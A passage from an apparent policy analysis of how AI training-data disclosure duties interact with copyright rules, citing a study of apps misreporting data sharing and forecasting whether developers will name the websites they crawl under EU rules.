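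Outsiders would therefore learn most from a strict disclosure duty combined with either broad protection for training or a penalty for piracy alone. Developers who had bought their books could then answer honestly without admitting to anything unlawful. A strict duty combined with a general licence requirement would force the largest changes in training sets, but it would also give companies the strongest reason to omit sources from their disclosures.

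False disclosure can be common when few people check. Kesler (2025) checked what 852 apps in 19 countries disclosed about sharing device identifiers for advertising against what the apps did. About 40% did not comply, and those apps earned at least 10% more advertising revenue than they would have by complying. Outsiders can catch an app by monitoring the data it sends, but they can't observe a finished training run that way. An AI developer would therefore be less likely to be caught unless an auditor had access to the data and the training records.

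If disclosure rules require only a general form, there is about a 75% chance that most large developers will still decline to name the websites they crawl, whichever way the courts rule. This estimate is based on the first weeks under the EU's threat of fines, when developers published dozens of summaries but no lists of domains. The forecast would be wrong if most of the largest developers' EU summaries listed specific crawled domains by the end of 2028.
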